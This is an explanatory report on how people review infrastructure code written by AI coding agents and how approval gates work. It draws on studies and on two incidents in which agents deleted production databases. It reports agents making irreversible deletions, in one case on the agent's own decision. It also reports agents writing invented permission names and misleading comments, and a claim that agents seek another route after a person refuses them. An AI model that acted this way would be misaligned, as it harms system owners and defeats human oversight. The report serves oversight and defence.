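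Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, could make this worse. Spinellis distinguishes errors of commission, where people accept a wrong suggestion, from errors of omission, where they overlook a problem the automation failed to address. Approving `s3:ListObjects` because an agent wrote it would be an error of commission, while missing it because Terraform's validation passed would be an error of omission. Errors of omission seem the bigger danger for infrastructure code, because a reviewer who distrusts the agent can still trust Terraform's checks, which are reliable for the names they cover.

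This argument draws on general psychology and on studies of automation in other fields, so it needs testing on code review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias, fatigue and calibration (how well trust matches reliability) among the effects on reviewers that still need controlled and field studies.

### Whether polish makes people check less

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from 9,830 conversations with its model Claude during one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool. Users in those conversations clarified their goal 14.7 percentage points more often than other users, but they pointed out missing context 5.2 points less often, checked facts 3.7 points less often, and questioned the model's reasoning 3.1 points less often.

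One explanation Anthropic offers is that users treat work that looks finished as finished. But people may also ask for artifacts when appearance matters more than factual accuracy, as in web page design. The researchers could see only what users typed, so they would not know if an engineer had checked a permission in AWS's documentation. These users had also requested the output themselves, so they were more like the engineer who gives an agent its task than the colleague who later reviews the pull request.

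Polish matters when people choose between pieces of code. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to compare pairs of patches for four real security vulnerabilities. Language models had written all the patches, and every patch passed the relevant tests. Of the 93 participants in the final analysis, 86% said readability had influenced their choices, and 82% said comments had.

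Readability wasn't the only factor, though. Participants mentioned security in 45% of their explanations and ease of understanding in 36%. A few chose a patch they found harder to read because they could see in the code that it checked its input more strictly. A reviewer comparing a policy that uses `s3:ListObjects` with one that uses `s3:ListBucket` would see no such advantage in the second, which is the correct one.

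Explanations are a large part of what makes generated code look polished. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help people judge such code. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. The 86 participants, about two-thirds of them professional developers, each saw a series of short Python functions with an assertion about what the function returns, and decided whether the assertion was correct. Some assertions came with a comment, which could be accurate or flawed.

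The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. They took an average of 123 seconds to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. There was no evidence that more experienced programmers did better.

The programmers in this experiment rejected about half of the wrong assertions and a quarter of the right ones. Suppose a reviewer judged 20 names in a change from memory at those rates, and one of the names was invented. The reviewer would flag about five real names and have an even chance of catching the invented one. Names could be harder to judge than assertions, because the programmers had everything they needed on the screen and didn't have to rely on memory.

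Comments didn't improve accuracy overall, even when they were correct. The harmful ones left out a condition that the assertion imposed. With these comments, programmers judged 54% of assertions correctly, compared with 63% with no comment, though that gap may be due to chance. They were significantly less accurate than with exact comments, and significantly more confident than with no comment (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99).

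This is good evidence that an explanation can make people more confident without improving their judgement, but it may not apply to every misleading comment. The claim that `prevent_destroy` makes a bucket impossible to delete is an overstatement, whereas the significant drop in accuracy was for comments that said too little. Kaufman and colleagues also tested only AI-generated assertions, so we can't tell whether people would have judged human-written ones better.

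### What an AI label changes

*The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people lower their guard and accept more mistakes when code is labelled as AI-written. Its 385 participants reviewed a code change and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to it, much like the suggestions that GitHub users can accept with one click. The code was either simple or complex, the revision was either correct or incorrect, and a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI.

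The label had no statistically supported effect on participants' decisions, but complexity did. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label result counts against a simple form of automation bias, in which the word "AI" alone makes people careless, although the experiment could have missed a small effect. It doesn't show that generated code is as easy to review as human code, because the experiment varied the label, and code can be equally fluent under either label.

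The effect of complexity is worrying for infrastructure code. When an agent builds a whole architecture in one pull request, the reviewer has to work out how several roles, policies and networks fit together, and probably has less attention left to check whether each permission name is real.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, also found no effect of an AI label, this time on people's opinions of the code. Each of 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. A sentence in the commit message (the author's description of the change) stated whether the author had used AI. The label made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author, or to the number of comments.

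Nearly all of these engineers (98%) used AI to write their own code, which may explain the result. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study at a Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as less competent, but almost all of the penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have overlooked the sentence, which wasn't highlighted.

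The author's rank did affect the ratings. Engineers rated identical code as less secure and lower in quality when it was attributed to a Level 1 engineer rather than a Principal Engineer. If a senior engineer's name appears on an agent's pull request, reviewers may likewise credit the code with expertise that nobody applied to it.

Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the published results cover ratings and comment counts, not how many bugs the engineers found. Some engineers left no comments even on the buggy code, so the researchers started requiring at least one comment partway through the study.

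An AI label had a clearer effect on the students who chose between security patches. After each choice, Iannone and colleagues told participants that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, then let them change their minds. In fact, no person had written either patch. Participants switched in 17% of cases when told that an AI had written their chosen patch, compared with 6% when told that a person had. The 14 professionals switched equally rarely under both labels, but they made only four switches in total, so this is weak evidence about professionals in general.

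This is the opposite of automation bias, but it doesn't improve judgement. Some participants abandoned a patch they had just judged better, apparently because of a false statement about who wrote it. A reviewer with the same attitude might reject an agent's correct policy and approve a colleague's policy that contains `s3:ListObjects`.

Labels can also affect how long people look at code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 32 practitioners who each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. The files came from open-source projects and predated ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so people had written all the code. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and varied which participants saw each label.

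Participants spent longer looking at labelled code. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, on one 25-line passage, but made almost no difference on very short ones. The study also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between points of focus, because longer jumps suggest skimming. The jumps were about the same length with and without the label, so the researchers concluded that participants took more time but were no more thorough.

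Jump length is only a rough measure of thoroughness, because people can think harder about a line without moving their eyes differently. The extra time may have been useful, since Khojah and colleagues mention earlier research in which people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't count how many the participants found. Looking at the code for 15 more seconds would do little to expose an invented permission, which a reviewer could probably check in AWS's documentation in 30 seconds.

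Each label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Half of them treated it as a requirement and compared the code with it. This is a sensible way to check intent, but it wouldn't expose an invented name that fits the request. If an engineer asks for a policy that lets a program list the logs, the invented action `s3:ListObjects` looks like what they wanted.

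The most encouraging result comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*. They gave 28 people from a university community three Java projects containing faulty code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The half who knew where the code had come from validated and repaired it better than the other half, put more effort into searching, and reported a higher mental workload.

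Knowing that a model wrote the code can improve people's work, at least in a small group under observation. But participants could find the bugs using the instructions and the project. For example, the generated code for a lion dealt with feathers instead of fur. Tang and colleagues also barred participants from browsing the internet, so the experiment couldn't show whether the informed group would have looked up more names in outside documentation.

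Any benefit may also fade with repetition. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reviewers may stop noticing an AI label when nearly every change in a codebase carries one. A label works best as a warning when it is fairly rare, which isn't possible for a team that does most of its work through agents.

### Distrust and the evidence reviewers accept

Most reviewers say they are wary of AI-written changes. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% initially trusted the AI-written ones less, 24% trusted both equally, and 11% trusted the AI-written ones more. Respondents also said they review the two differently.

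| Respondents who... | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start with high or very high trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly when tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly when they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Run or inspect tests to verify complicated logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
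| Rewrite some of the logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

These answers are self-reports, and people may be less careful than they believe. Many practitioners in the eye-tracking study said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the recordings showed only that they had looked at it for longer.

Some of the reported changes should help reviewers catch fabrications. Respondents gave more priority to running AI-written code, which can expose an invented permission if the test reaches the cloud service. Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 29% mentioned code that looks right but is wrong, a category that includes hallucinated behaviour. Blocking a change when uncertain is also sensible, but a reviewer won't block a change over an invented name they don't doubt.

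The greater reliance on personal reasoning is less helpful. It makes sense for complicated logic, especially if the reviewer suspects that the model's own tests are superficial. But it can't establish whether a name exists. Suppose a reviewer works through the critical cases for the log-reading policy from the earlier example:

1. The program asks for a log file. The policy includes `s3:GetObject`, so AWS should allow it.
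2. The program asks for a list of the bucket's contents. The policy includes `s3:ListObjects`, so AWS should allow that too.
3. The program tries to delete a file. The policy includes no permission for this, so AWS should refuse.

The reasoning is sound in every case, but the prediction in step 2 is wrong because it depends on the false assumption that `s3:ListObjects` is a real permission. Working through more cases wouldn't help, since every case that involves listing would depend on the same assumption. Reasoning by analogy could even strengthen the mistake, because S3 permissions often share the name of their operation, and a careful reviewer would therefore expect ListObjects to need `s3:ListObjects`. The real name is an exception that AWS chose, and a reviewer can learn it only from AWS's documentation, experience or a test.

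Running the program with this policy in a trial account would expose the problem, but a successful `terraform plan` would not. A reviewer who relies less on tests and more on reasoning is less likely to catch this kind of error.

Reviewers can catch some false claims about features by reasoning. A reviewer who sees `prevent_destroy` inside the bucket's block might ask what happens if someone deletes the whole block, and realise that the protection would disappear with it. The setting's position in the file is a clue to this limit, but a permission name contains no similar clue.

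### Whether distrust leads to a lookup

An AI label can improve detection only if it makes reviewers look up more names or recognise more false ones from memory. Reviewers don't learn which names AWS uses from the label, so although it may make them more willing to reject a name from memory, they would probably reject more real names too.

More lookups would help a great deal. With the illustrative values used earlier in the detection formula, a reviewer who looks up one name in five catches 27% of fabrications. If the label led them to look up two in five, they would catch 44%:

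p = 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.44

If it only made them read the same lines for longer, the figure would stay close to 27%. None of these studies measured how often reviewers looked names up in outside documentation, so it is unclear which possibility is closer to what happens. Distrust of AI-written code is common, and a label can increase the attention people give it, but nobody has shown that either leads reviewers to catch more fabrications. General distrust applies equally to every line an agent writes, so it doesn't help a reviewer choose which names to look up.

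## What approval gates in agent workflows achieve

An approval gate lets a person step in when an agent has misunderstood its task or is about to delete something important. It is much less likely to expose a fabrication that has survived to that point, because the person either doesn't see the invented name or sees it without any sign that it is false.

### What a person sees at each gate

Agent workflows commonly have gates for approving four things: a single command, the agent's proposed steps, a pull request, and a Terraform plan before it is applied. In the earlier log-bucket example, three fabrications got past the automatic checks: the machine size `t3.tiny`, the permission `s3:ListObjects`, and a comment claiming that `prevent_destroy` makes the bucket impossible to delete. The last three columns show whether each fabrication appears at each gate.

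| Gate | What the person sees | What is hidden | `t3.tiny` | `s3:ListObjects` | False comment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single command, here `terraform apply tfplan` | The command | What the saved plan contains | No | No | No |
| Agent's proposed steps | A summary in plain language | The code, which doesn't exist yet | Rarely | Rarely | Possibly |
| Pull request | Changed lines, description, check results | Commands the agent ran on the way | Yes | Yes | Yes |
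| Terraform plan | Resources and settings that would change | Comments, and values Terraform can't know yet | Yes | Not if the bucket is new | No |

In its original default mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Other tools show the user less, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives examples of prompts that read "Allow this action?" with no context.

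Even the full text of a command may not show what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Similarly, `terraform apply tfplan` carries out a saved plan without Terraform's usual request for confirmation. The reviewer may have seen the fabrications earlier, when the agent asked to write the file, but that request was one of many.

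When an agent proposes its steps in advance, an engineer can judge the approach before any code exists. A step such as "let the program list and read the logs" matches what the engineer wanted but contains no permission name to check. A false claim about a feature is more likely to appear in the plan than a made-up permission name is. If the agent proposes to add `prevent_destroy` so that nobody can delete the bucket, an engineer who knows the setting can correct the claim immediately.

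The Terraform plan leaves out comments, and in this example it leaves out the permission too. The policy refers to the identifier of a bucket that AWS hasn't created yet, so Terraform can't complete the policy and displays all of it as `(known after apply)`. Someone who approves the first deployment from the plan alone can see that a policy will be created but not what it allows. Only the pull request shows all three fabrications, and the reviewer still has to recognise them as false.

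Teams can also choose which actions need a gate. The agents in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific workflows, can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking. They need confirmation to submit a workflow or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because an agent could otherwise change its own permission settings. A Terraform team could similarly let the agent edit files freely but require approval before the apply step. This would spare people many prompts, but nobody would have to look at the code until the pull request.

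### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless and someone who read every prompt closely would approve nearly all of them too.

The same article describes a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

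The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so people protecting their own systems may do better. Anthropic also used the result to justify a product decision. But fabrications would probably be harder to catch than these commands, because an invented permission doesn't look dangerous the way a command that deletes a database does.

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts with "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Saving a policy with an invented permission is none of these, so the classifier would probably allow it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

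By June 2026, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't explain what the action would do.

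Developers who review code carefully can still approve an agent's actions with little scrutiny. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

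The survey covered seven types of action, including changes to infrastructure, deployment, database or production settings. For each type, 21% to 36% of developers said they often approved it without close review. Those who inspected the changed lines in generated code were less likely to approve infrastructure changes this way. These are self-reports from volunteers, but people have little reason to exaggerate how carelessly they approve things.

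Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review more carefully. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust.

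### What pull request records show

Many AI-written pull requests in open-source projects are merged with no recorded comment from a second person. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests that people wrote with and without AI help, from the same projects and period. They used Git's record of who last edited each line to determine whether an author already owned any of the code. The table shows the share of merged pull requests that received no feedback from anyone except the author and bots.

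| Author's prior ownership | Written with AI | Written without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top half of code owners | 61% | 15% |
| Lower half of code owners | 58% | 23% |
| None | 87% | 23% |

The paper's summary gives approximately 80% for authors without ownership, but that matches the overall rate of 79% for all three groups. The counts for authors without ownership are 11,817 out of 13,618, or 87%. These pull requests merged in about four hours on average, compared with almost four days for similar authors working without AI.

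Some of the gap may come from how the study counts outside feedback. When an agent opens a pull request from its own account, a comment from the engineer who requested the work counts as outside feedback. Fewer than 2% of merged pull requests from agent accounts had no such feedback. If the engineer opens the pull request instead, the same check doesn't count, because the engineer is the author.

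Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests had no review. AI tools alone reviewed most of the others, so people helped review only about 16% of the total. The share was higher in repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, where human reviewers took part in 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. The low overall figure may therefore partly reflect projects that review few pull requests, whoever writes them.

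But in those shared repositories, 26% of the human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on human pull requests. Duma and colleagues counted every human comment as human review unless it was an instruction to an AI tool or another automated system, so the count includes comments that only said "lgtm" (looks good to me).

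*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code and found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on agents' code than on human-written code. Review rates for agents' code could still be low, because a pull request that nobody discussed contributes no conversations. The extra rounds may also be spent getting the agent to correct its work.

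Two other studies suggest that most accepted agent code merges as the agent wrote it. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) found review comments, including comments by bots, on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests (22%). On average, 74% of agent pull requests merged without modification. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read the records of 364 merged pull requests and found that reviewers had prompted or made changes in 15%. These changes commonly dealt with missing tests, the set-up of automatic checks, or the project's conventions.

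Some reviewers also draw on knowledge of the repository beyond the changed lines. Farrag's *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests name something that exists elsewhere in the repository. The true share is probably higher because the method misses many references. Knowing the repository helps a reviewer notice when an agent has overlooked an existing function, but it doesn't help them check whether an AWS permission name is real.

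All these records miss private review. An engineer may read an agent's work before opening the pull request or discuss it with a colleague in a call, and a reviewer can approve a change without commenting. Companies may also require approvals that a small open-source project doesn't. Visible evidence of review is rare in these records, but it sets only a lower limit on how often somebody looked. Several of the studies also use the same collection of pull requests, called AIDev, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used separate data.

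Reviewers say they apply stricter standards than the records suggest. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners, apparently the same people as in the trust survey described earlier. Of these, 67% said they require AI-written pull requests to pass automatic checks or tests before they start reviewing, and 57% said they require a clear description or statement of intent. For security-sensitive code that had passed its checks, only 5% said they were likely to accept an AI-written revision without further explanation, compared with 8% for a human-written revision.

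One respondent reported finding changes that pass tests and automatic checks but refer to interfaces that don't exist. This is direct, if anecdotal, evidence that people sometimes catch fabrications that those checks miss. The respondent now routinely runs AI-written changes locally, so running the code may have exposed the missing interfaces. Infrastructure code is harder to run locally.

### Records for infrastructure files

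The largest study of infrastructure code, *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026), covers merging rather than review. It uses 349,156 pull requests that changed files for Terraform, CloudFormation and three similar tools. Agents accounted for fewer than 100 of these a month before May 2025 and for 8,057 in May 2026, nearly a quarter of that month's total.

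Projects merged 87% of the pull requests that contained traces of an agent but came from a person's or bot's account, compared with 79% of human ones. Within the same repository, however, they merged these agent-assisted pull requests less often than human ones, by 4 percentage points. The gap was 10 points for pull requests that openly identified an agent as their author. Reviewers may be more cautious when they know an agent is involved, but the two kinds of agent pull requests could also differ in quality.

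Projects usually gave no reason when they refused agent pull requests. Barrak and colleagues estimate that maintainers explicitly rejected only about 3% to 6% of these refused requests. Even if many reviewers had turned down changes because of invented names, that reason would seldom appear in these records.

Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, looked for signs of review in merged pull requests that changed both an application and its infrastructure. In two collections of agent pull requests from mid-2025, 43% and 56% merged with no review or comment from another person, compared with 19% of those written by humans. Half of the unreviewed agent pull requests merged within about half an hour.

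The 56% and 19% come from only about 80 pull requests each, and most of the infrastructure files were instructions for automatic testing and deployment. Files that declare cloud resources appeared in at most 10% of the agent pull requests. This is good evidence that agents' changes to deployment files often merge without visible review, but weaker evidence that their Terraform changes do.

### What an approval tells us

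How much an approval means depends on how differently the reviewer treats sound and faulty changes. Let *f* be the share of changes with a surviving fabrication, *a* the chance that the reviewer approves one of them, and *s* the chance that the reviewer approves a sound change. The share of approved changes that are still faulty is:

**f·a ÷ (f·a + (1 − f)·s)**

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of changes contain a surviving fabrication, and the reviewer approves 97% of sound changes and 80% of faulty ones. Out of 1,000 changes, the reviewer approves 873 sound ones and 80 faulty ones, so the faulty share falls from 10% before review to 8.4% after it (80 ÷ 953). The table shows how the result changes when only the approval rate for faulty changes varies.

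| Faulty changes the reviewer approves | Faulty among 1,000 changes, after approval | Share of approved changes that are faulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 97%, the same as for sound changes | 97 | 10.0% |
| 80% | 80 | 8.4% |
| 73%, from the earlier 27% detection rate | 73 | 7.7% |
| 10%, with lookup | 10 | 1.1% |

In the first row, the reviewer approves faulty changes as readily as sound ones, so approval is no evidence that a change is free of fabrications. With lookup, it becomes strong evidence.

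Overall approval rates hide much of this difference. The reviewer who misses 80% of faulty changes approves 95% of all changes, and the reviewer who looks up names approves 88%. The second reviewer lets through one-eighth as many faulty changes, but a manager who saw only the approval rates might think that reviewer was just a little stricter.

A second gate of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If two reviewers each approved 80% of faulty changes and 97% of sound ones, independently of each other, 7.0% of the changes that passed both would still be faulty. In practice, the second reviewer may also check less carefully because a colleague has already approved the change.

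### Two cases of deleted production systems

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, was deploying website changes with Terraform and Claude Code. The agent destroyed the platform's production infrastructure, including a database with two and a half years of student submissions and its automatic snapshots. Restoring the database took about 24 hours and help from Amazon's support staff. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev blames his overreliance on the agent.

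The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* adds that an outdated state file, Terraform's record of the resources it manages, had been restored, and that a `terraform destroy` command "was allowed to run". That wording doesn't make clear whether Grigorev approved a prompt for the command or didn't stop it.

Either way, he could have learned little from the command alone, because `terraform destroy` looks the same whether the state file lists a few temporary servers or a company's whole production system. Terraform can list everything it would destroy before it starts, and a production database on that list would have been a clear warning. A gate that displayed the list could have prevented the loss if he had read it.

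Rootly's interview with Grigorev, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, notes that he knows Terraform well enough to include it in his courses, so lack of skill doesn't explain the mistake. The interview describes a series of small decisions that each sounded reasonable.

In the second case, in April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and all backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent decided to do this on its own after misinterpreting a routine task, and mentions no human approval. The account is an AI-generated summary, so its details are less reliable than Grigorev's. If the timing is right, the deletion was too fast for anyone to read a log and intervene,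 so only a gate before the command, or access rights that didn't allow the deletion, could have stopped it.

Both agents used real commands that worked as designed, and neither account describes a fabrication as the cause, so checking whether names exist would not have helped. Gates that show the effects of an action, such as a Terraform plan, would have helped, but they can fail to show an invented permission or a false comment.

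### Conditions for meaningful oversight

An approval is only a formality unless the person giving it has the right information, the competence and time to use it, and the power to refuse. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act set out similar conditions for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, though neither mentions time. Article 14 will require providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 will require organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

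Most coding agents probably fall outside these rules. The high-risk categories include safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, but an agent that writes Terraform for an ordinary company website would not normally count. For most teams, Article 14 is therefore a useful benchmark rather than a legal duty.

The information a reviewer needs depends on the error. They can judge a deletion from a list of what would disappear, but to check whether `s3:ListObjects` exists they need AWS's list of permissions, which none of the four gates displays by default. So a gate can meet the first condition for one kind of error and fail it for another.

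Reviewers are often short of time. In Barrak and colleagues' data, the median agent-assisted infrastructure pull request that didn't identify an agent as the author changed 302 lines. At the careful pace of 300 lines an hour, reading it takes about an hour, not counting any lookups. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agent-generated code.

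Competence has to match the question too. Grigorev could teach Terraform, but he needed to know which state file the agent was using.

Refusing an agent's request only works if it stops the change. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another way to complete a task when a person denies them permission. An agent refused permission to run `terraform apply` might try to make the same change through Amazon's command-line tool. A refusal is harder to get around if the agent has no credentials to change the live system. Reviewers must also be free to refuse on suspicion, since they may doubt a name before they can prove it is invented.

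### What gates do well

There is a good case for using approval gates to catch misunderstandings. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey most often stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). People can judge all of these problems by what they intended, without consulting documentation.

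Plan approval seems particularly suited to this. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some users may be changing their minds rather than catching mistakes, but they are clearly not approving plans automatically. Plans also appear less often than requests to approve commands, and users are well placed to judge them.

Gates also establish who is responsible for a change. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 42% of the practitioners said that before reviewing AI-written code, they wanted evidence that a known person would maintain it. A named approver has a reason to check the change, and colleagues know whom to ask when something breaks. But the approval mainly determines who gets blamed if the approver had no practical way to discover an invented permission.

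An approval gate before the apply step can limit damage even when nobody has spotted the fabrication. If a team approves and applies a bucket, a server and an access policy separately, an invented instance type such as `t3.tiny` causes only the server to fail, and the engineers can fix it before they continue. This doesn't help with fabrications that cause no error, such as an invented permission in a statement meant to block access.

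## How to set up review so that fabrications are caught

Reviewers catch more fabrications when they don't have to rely on memory. A program can look up most of the names that pass Terraform's standard checks, so a team should run one before the review and have reviewers check only the few claims the program can't. Nobody appears to have tested the measures below on infrastructure code with fabrications that pass the standard checks. The case for these measures is based on how they work and on experiments with other kinds of code.

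### Documentation for the model

Putting the right documentation in a model's prompt reduces the need for it to guess names. Jain and colleagues, whose CloudAPIBench tasks showed that models handle rare cloud functions poorly, also tested this remedy. The model drafted a call, a search program used the draft to find documentation for a similar function, and the model tried again with it in the prompt. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's calls that were valid.

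| Documentation | Common functions | Rare functions | All functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 94% | 39% | 66% |
| Always | 55% | 48% | 51% |
| Only when needed | 94% | 55% | 75% |

Always adding documentation made GPT-4o worse overall. The researchers set the search to include the right page only half the time, and a wrong page often led the model away from a function it already knew. In the third row, the program searched only if the drafted function was missing from an index of real ones, or if the model had given any part of the name a probability below 80%. Under this rule, it fetched documentation for 3% of the tasks with common functions and 51% of those with rare ones.

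The remedy requires an up-to-date index, longer prompts, and sometimes a second attempt by the model. A full page added 685 tokens (word fragments) on average, but a short description with a list of arguments added only 95 and worked almost as well for one small model. Only the index check is possible when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities. These results are from 2024, and newer models may be harder to mislead with a wrong page.

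Documentation helps with Terraform too. Nekrasov and colleagues raised GPT-4o's overall success on their benchmark from 27% to 63% by adding provider documentation and schema information to its prompts. About a quarter of the scripts still failed the technical checks, and others passed them without matching what the user wanted. The provider's documentation also describes an access policy as a piece of text, without listing every permission that can go in it. An agent that searches only there could still write the nonexistent permission `s3:ListObjects`, so it also needs AWS's list of permissions.

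### Fixed versions and approved sources

A lookup can give the wrong answer if it uses the wrong provider version. Terraform records each provider's exact version and checksums in `.terraform.lock.hcl`. Keeping this file with the code lets the agent, the automatic checks and the reviewer all use the same schema. The reviewer still has to select that version on the documentation site, which shows the latest one by default.

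The lock file doesn't cover modules, so each module needs an exact version number, or a commit hash if it comes from a Git repository. Pinning versions can't stop the cloud service from changing, and a team that never upgrades will eventually have many outdated names to replace at once.

Existence checks can't catch a fabricated package that an attacker has registered, but limiting downloads to approved sources can block it. The team keeps an internal registry of packages and modules that someone has examined, and blocks downloads from anywhere else. The block has to apply on the agent's machine, because a malicious module can do damage before the review. The registry offers little protection if the person who approves new packages gets ten requests a day and approves them because a web page looks convincing.

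### Linters for permissions and Kubernetes fields

A linter is a program that checks code for known kinds of mistakes. Access Analyzer and Parliament can check permission names this way before the review. The free tool kubeconform compares Kubernetes files with the schema for a chosen version, and its strict mode rejects fields that aren't in the schema.

These tools can miss things without any obvious sign. Kubeconform needs a separate schema for each custom resource type, and teams can tell it to skip types that have none. It also accepts invented annotations, so catching those requires a separate policy rule. A permission linter that reads Terraform's plan would miss `s3:ListObjects` in the log-bucket example, because the plan shows the whole policy as `(known after apply)`. If the team wrote the bucket's address in the policy as plain text, Terraform could show the full policy. The pipeline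 should report any skipped check as skipped, so that nobody mistakes it for a pass.

### Trial deployment

A trial deployment tests names against the cloud service itself. The team applies the change in a separate account that has no production data, runs the software, and then deletes everything it created. In the log-bucket example, this would expose `t3.tiny` immediately, but it would expose the false permission only if the test lists the bucket's contents. If a policy is meant to block an action, the test has to attempt that action and confirm that AWS denies it.

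This is the most realistic check, but also the slowest and most expensive, because some databases take a long time to create and leftover resources cost money. An emulator such as LocalStack is cheaper, but by default it doesn't enforce access policies, so a program with the wrong permission could pass its tests. Neither method would expose the false comment about `prevent_destroy` unless someone tested that claim directly.

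### Evidence attached to the change

Reviewers can use the results of these checks more easily if they appear beside the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends putting provenance, the record of where something came from, in the place where review happens. For infrastructure code, a program could list each provider name that a change introduces, what it compared the name with, and the result. Each row would link to the documentation for the exact version or include an extract from the schema. A report on a version of the log-bucket change with corrected versioning might include these rows:

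| Item | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `versioning_configuration` | Schema of the fixed provider version | Exists |
| `t3.tiny` | Machine sizes available in the region | Not found |
| `s3:GetObject` | AWS's list of permissions | Exists |
| `s3:ListObjects` | AWS's list of permissions | Not found |
| Comment about `prevent_destroy` | – | Not checked |

The pipeline should stop the change if any name is "Not found", so the agent can correct it before a person reviews it. The reviewer then has one item to look up instead of dozens. In the earlier illustration, looking up most names instead of a few nearly tripled the detection rate. An automatic report could have a similar effect without taking up the reviewer's time.

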